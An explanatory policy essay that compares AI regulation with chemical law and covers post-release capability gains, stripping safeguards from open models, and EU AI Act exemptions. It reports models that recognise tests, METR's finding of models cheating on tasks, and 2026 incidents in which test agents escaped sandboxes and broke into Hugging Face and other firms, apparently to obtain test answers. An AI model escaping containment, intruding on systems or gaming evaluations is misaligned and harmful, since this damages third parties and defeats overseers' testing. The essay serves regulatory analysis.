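PFOA shows what can happen when a company keeps such evidence to itself. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* dates the first warning to about 1961, when DuPont's toxicologists noticed that low doses of PFAS seemed to enlarge rats' livers. According to the essay, the company later found and suppressed evidence of links to birth defects and prostate cancer.

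TSCA did not exist in 1961, but it was in force by 1981, when DuPont found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers at its West Virginia plant and learned that the chemical could pass to the fetus. In the 1980s the company also found PFOA in local drinking water. EPA learned of these results in 2001 from a lawyer for nearby residents. In 2005 DuPont settled EPA's claims, without admitting liability, for $10.25 million in penalties and $6.25 million in environmental projects, a total of less than six hours of its sales that year.

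By then PFOA had spread widely. It hardly breaks down in the environment, and the human body takes years to clear half of what it absorbs. A panel of scientists set up under a settlement with the residents later found probable links to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. Nobody can collect the PFOA already in rivers and soil, but exposure falls when companies stop making it. The average level in Americans' blood dropped by more than 70% between 1999 and 2018, as manufacturers phased the chemical out.

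PFOA was as toxic in 1961 as it is now, so an honest report made at any point would have stayed useful. But evidence about an AI model can go out of date even if the developer reports everything.

### How a released model becomes more dangerous

Even if nobody changes a released model's weights, new tools and better instructions can bring out more ability, and users have far more time to find them than the testers did. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Customers could then experiment with it for months.

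Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what happens when someone removes an open model's safeguards. They tested two families of models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters. Their measure combines how often a model answers questions on hazardous subjects correctly with how often it goes along with harmful requests:

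effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

This figure rose substantially once the safeguards were removed, and it rose more for larger models because they can answer more of the questions correctly. Suppose a small model can answer 40% of the questions correctly and a large one 75%, and that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both. The small model's score would rise from 2% to 38%, and the large one's from about 4% to 71%.

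Most of the increase in this example came from fewer refusals, since the model could already answer the questions. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor measure of the ability to make a weapon, and both model families are now old. Even so, a regulator who had tested only the version that refuses would have recorded 4% for a model that a customer could soon raise to 71%. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public documents that Meta, Alibaba or the Chinese developer DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

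A developer can avoid that mistake by testing a version of the model without safeguards before release. The result would still not cover abilities that someone later adds by training it on specialized data.

### Weights that nobody can recall

When a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can limit access or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June. It can't do either once it has published the weights, because other people hold copies.

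Published weights therefore resemble a persistent chemical. Most users eventually move to a newer model, so an old one may matter less each year. But if the old model can help with an attack, the fall in use does little to reduce that risk, since an attacker needs only one copy.

The decision rule for inconclusive tests can take this into account. Suppose the 50-to-1 ratio of harms, which gives a threshold of about 2%, assumes that the developer notices the danger and withdraws the model after three months. If the weights are public and the harm continues at the same rate for three years, the ratio rises to 600 to 1 and the threshold falls to about 0.17%. The developer of the model with a clean result and a 1.2% chance of being dangerous could sell access through its own servers but should not publish the weights.

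These numbers are invented, and they leave out the benefits that only open models have. Users can run an open model privately and adapt it to their own work, so needlessly restricting the publication of weights may do more harm than the example assumes.

### Who answers for a modified model

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers what governments could do about developers who modify other companies' models. One option is to regulate them directly, for instance by requiring them to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. But there are many of them, from individuals to large corporations, and they often know too little about the original model to judge what their changes have done. The European Commission's one-third rule is a version of this approach, but it currently covers hardly anyone.

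Governments could instead make the original developer responsible for limiting what others can do to its model. This would involve fewer companies, with more money and expertise. But no developer can foresee every modification, and one that fears blame may forbid harmless ones. The regulator may also have no way to step in when the developer's precautions fail.

A government could also issue voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies to modifiers, without adding new regulation. Williams and colleagues recommend guidance together with rules for original developers, and rules for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

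Chemical law can restrict either the manufacturer or the users. The GenX order limited whom DuPont could sell to, while significant new use rules bind the users themselves. Control through the developer suits an AI model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can inspect customers' fine-tuning data and refuse a job. A developer that publishes a model's weights has to take its precautions before release. After release, only rules for people who modify the model are left, and someone who removes safeguards to commit a crime is unlikely to file a notice.

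### Models that recognize a test

A chemical does not behave differently because it is in a laboratory, but some manufactured products have done so. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution until the test ended. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas an AI model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it to.

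Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. In early 2026 Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found no clear case of serious misbehaviour in a preliminary check of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo did not think the results were much evidence either way.

A clean result is less informative when a model recognizes the test, though recognition doesn't prove that the model is hiding anything, since a well-behaved model may also notice an artificial scenario. In the earlier invented example, 50 of 1,000 new models were dangerous, and a test caught 40 of them while wrongly flagging 95 safe ones. Suppose half of those 40 recognize the test and behave well during it. The test now catches 20 dangerous models and clears 30. Of the 885 models with clean results, about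 3.4% are dangerous, up from 1.2%. A regulator who would restrict any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous could no longer clear a model on this test alone.

A bad test result is still mostly informative, because a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test will probably misbehave at other times too. Evaluators can get better evidence of good behaviour by watching how a model acts in ordinary use, much as European regulators began measuring car emissions on the road after the Volkswagen scandal. But they can collect much of that evidence only after people have started using the model.

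Models can also distort results by cheating. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Cheating may raise a model's score above its actual skill at the task, but it can also be dangerous in itself, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026.

### Research exemptions for chemicals

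Premarket review assumes that a product can do little harm before it reaches the market. That is usually a fair assumption for chemicals, and both US and European law exempt research on that basis. Under TSCA, a company can make a new chemical in small quantities solely for research and development without filing a premanufacture notice. A technically qualified person must supervise the work, and the company must warn the people involved of any risks it knows about.

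REACH doesn't require registration below one tonne a year. A company that needs more to develop a product or process can get a five-year exemption by notifying ECHA. ECHA can impose conditions, such as keeping the substance away from the public and collecting any leftovers at the end.

These exemptions make sense because exposure is small. A few grams in a fume hood might poison a chemist but not the people of a nearby town. Under the US exemption, a company must still tell EPA if it discovers a substantial risk from a research chemical.

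For an AI model, research can involve much more exposure. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). A model with internet access can reach computers all over the world before release, even if only a few employees use it. Testers may also turn off its safeguards to find out what it can do.

### The incidents of 2026

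On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own models. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity and put the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

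Other companies soon reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's September 18 statement that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, using credentials it had guessed and believed were within the exercise's scope. OpenAI had further cases, including one in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and another involving a German website.

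In the Hugging Face case, the harm occurred while OpenAI was still testing what its models could do. Requiring approval before sale would not have prevented it, and requiring more testing before sale might have increased the risk unless developers also had to contain the models they test.

OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face breach under US state law. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The breach arguably meets some of these conditions, but much less clearly all of them.

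Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can judge whether a model was deceptive, or what future risk an incident implies, without the information a report would contain. Section 8(e) avoids much of this problem by requiring a company to report evidence of a substantial risk before anyone has been hurt. An AI developer could arguably not report that its model broke into another company's systems, even though a chemical maker might have to report a rat study with worrying results.

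### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" on AI models and systems before they reach the market or enter service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act doesn't specify what happens when a model creates those conditions by escaping from a test.

The European Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. It told MLex (2026) that internal use, including the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the law would need updating if the exemption covers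 such incidents.

The case against the Commission's view starts from the fact that the act regulates products. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the act is built around placing something on the market and putting it into service, so it is unclear how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the duties for models with systemic risk apply once a model is on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

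According to Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a law firm's guide for companies, the act generally excludes models that a company uses only internally, unless they are essential to a product or service or affect people's rights. A model that helps run a company's public chatbot might therefore be covered, while one that the company only tests might not.

The act covers AI systems that a provider supplies "for own use in the Union", so Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, argues that it generally covers internal deployment, except for systems built and used solely for scientific research. It probably doesn't cover testing before internal deployment. On this reading, whether the act applied to OpenAI's research model depends largely on whether staff were already using the model for their work when it escaped. A developer could object that it used the model only in California, but Pistillo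 considers whether the act might still apply if people use the model's output in the EU.

Lawmakers can exempt a contained experiment because it exposes few people to harm. That reason no longer applies once the model starts operating on other people's computers, whatever the experiment was for. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly told MLex that the act can't create "a regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves its test environment. But courts have to apply the act's text, which may not cover an unreleased model even if the exemption's purpose suggests it should.

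Reporting raises the same difficulty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but according to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on the RubyGems incident. The Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web notes that no deadline clearly applies when a model does something nobody intended but causes no measurable harm.

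Experts also disagree about what the AI Office could do to a company that broke the rules. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the office can't restrict models from the European market and that fines are the strongest measure it has. Soares reports that since August the office has been able to ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 93 of the act lists those measures. But a model that was never on the market can't be withdrawn from it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators clarify which precautions they could demand, perhaps including limits on a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem.

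The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on October 14 that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, the Commission asked whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

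On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that, despite the research exemption, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. To win on that theory, the Commission would have to show that the duty applied before the model went on sale.
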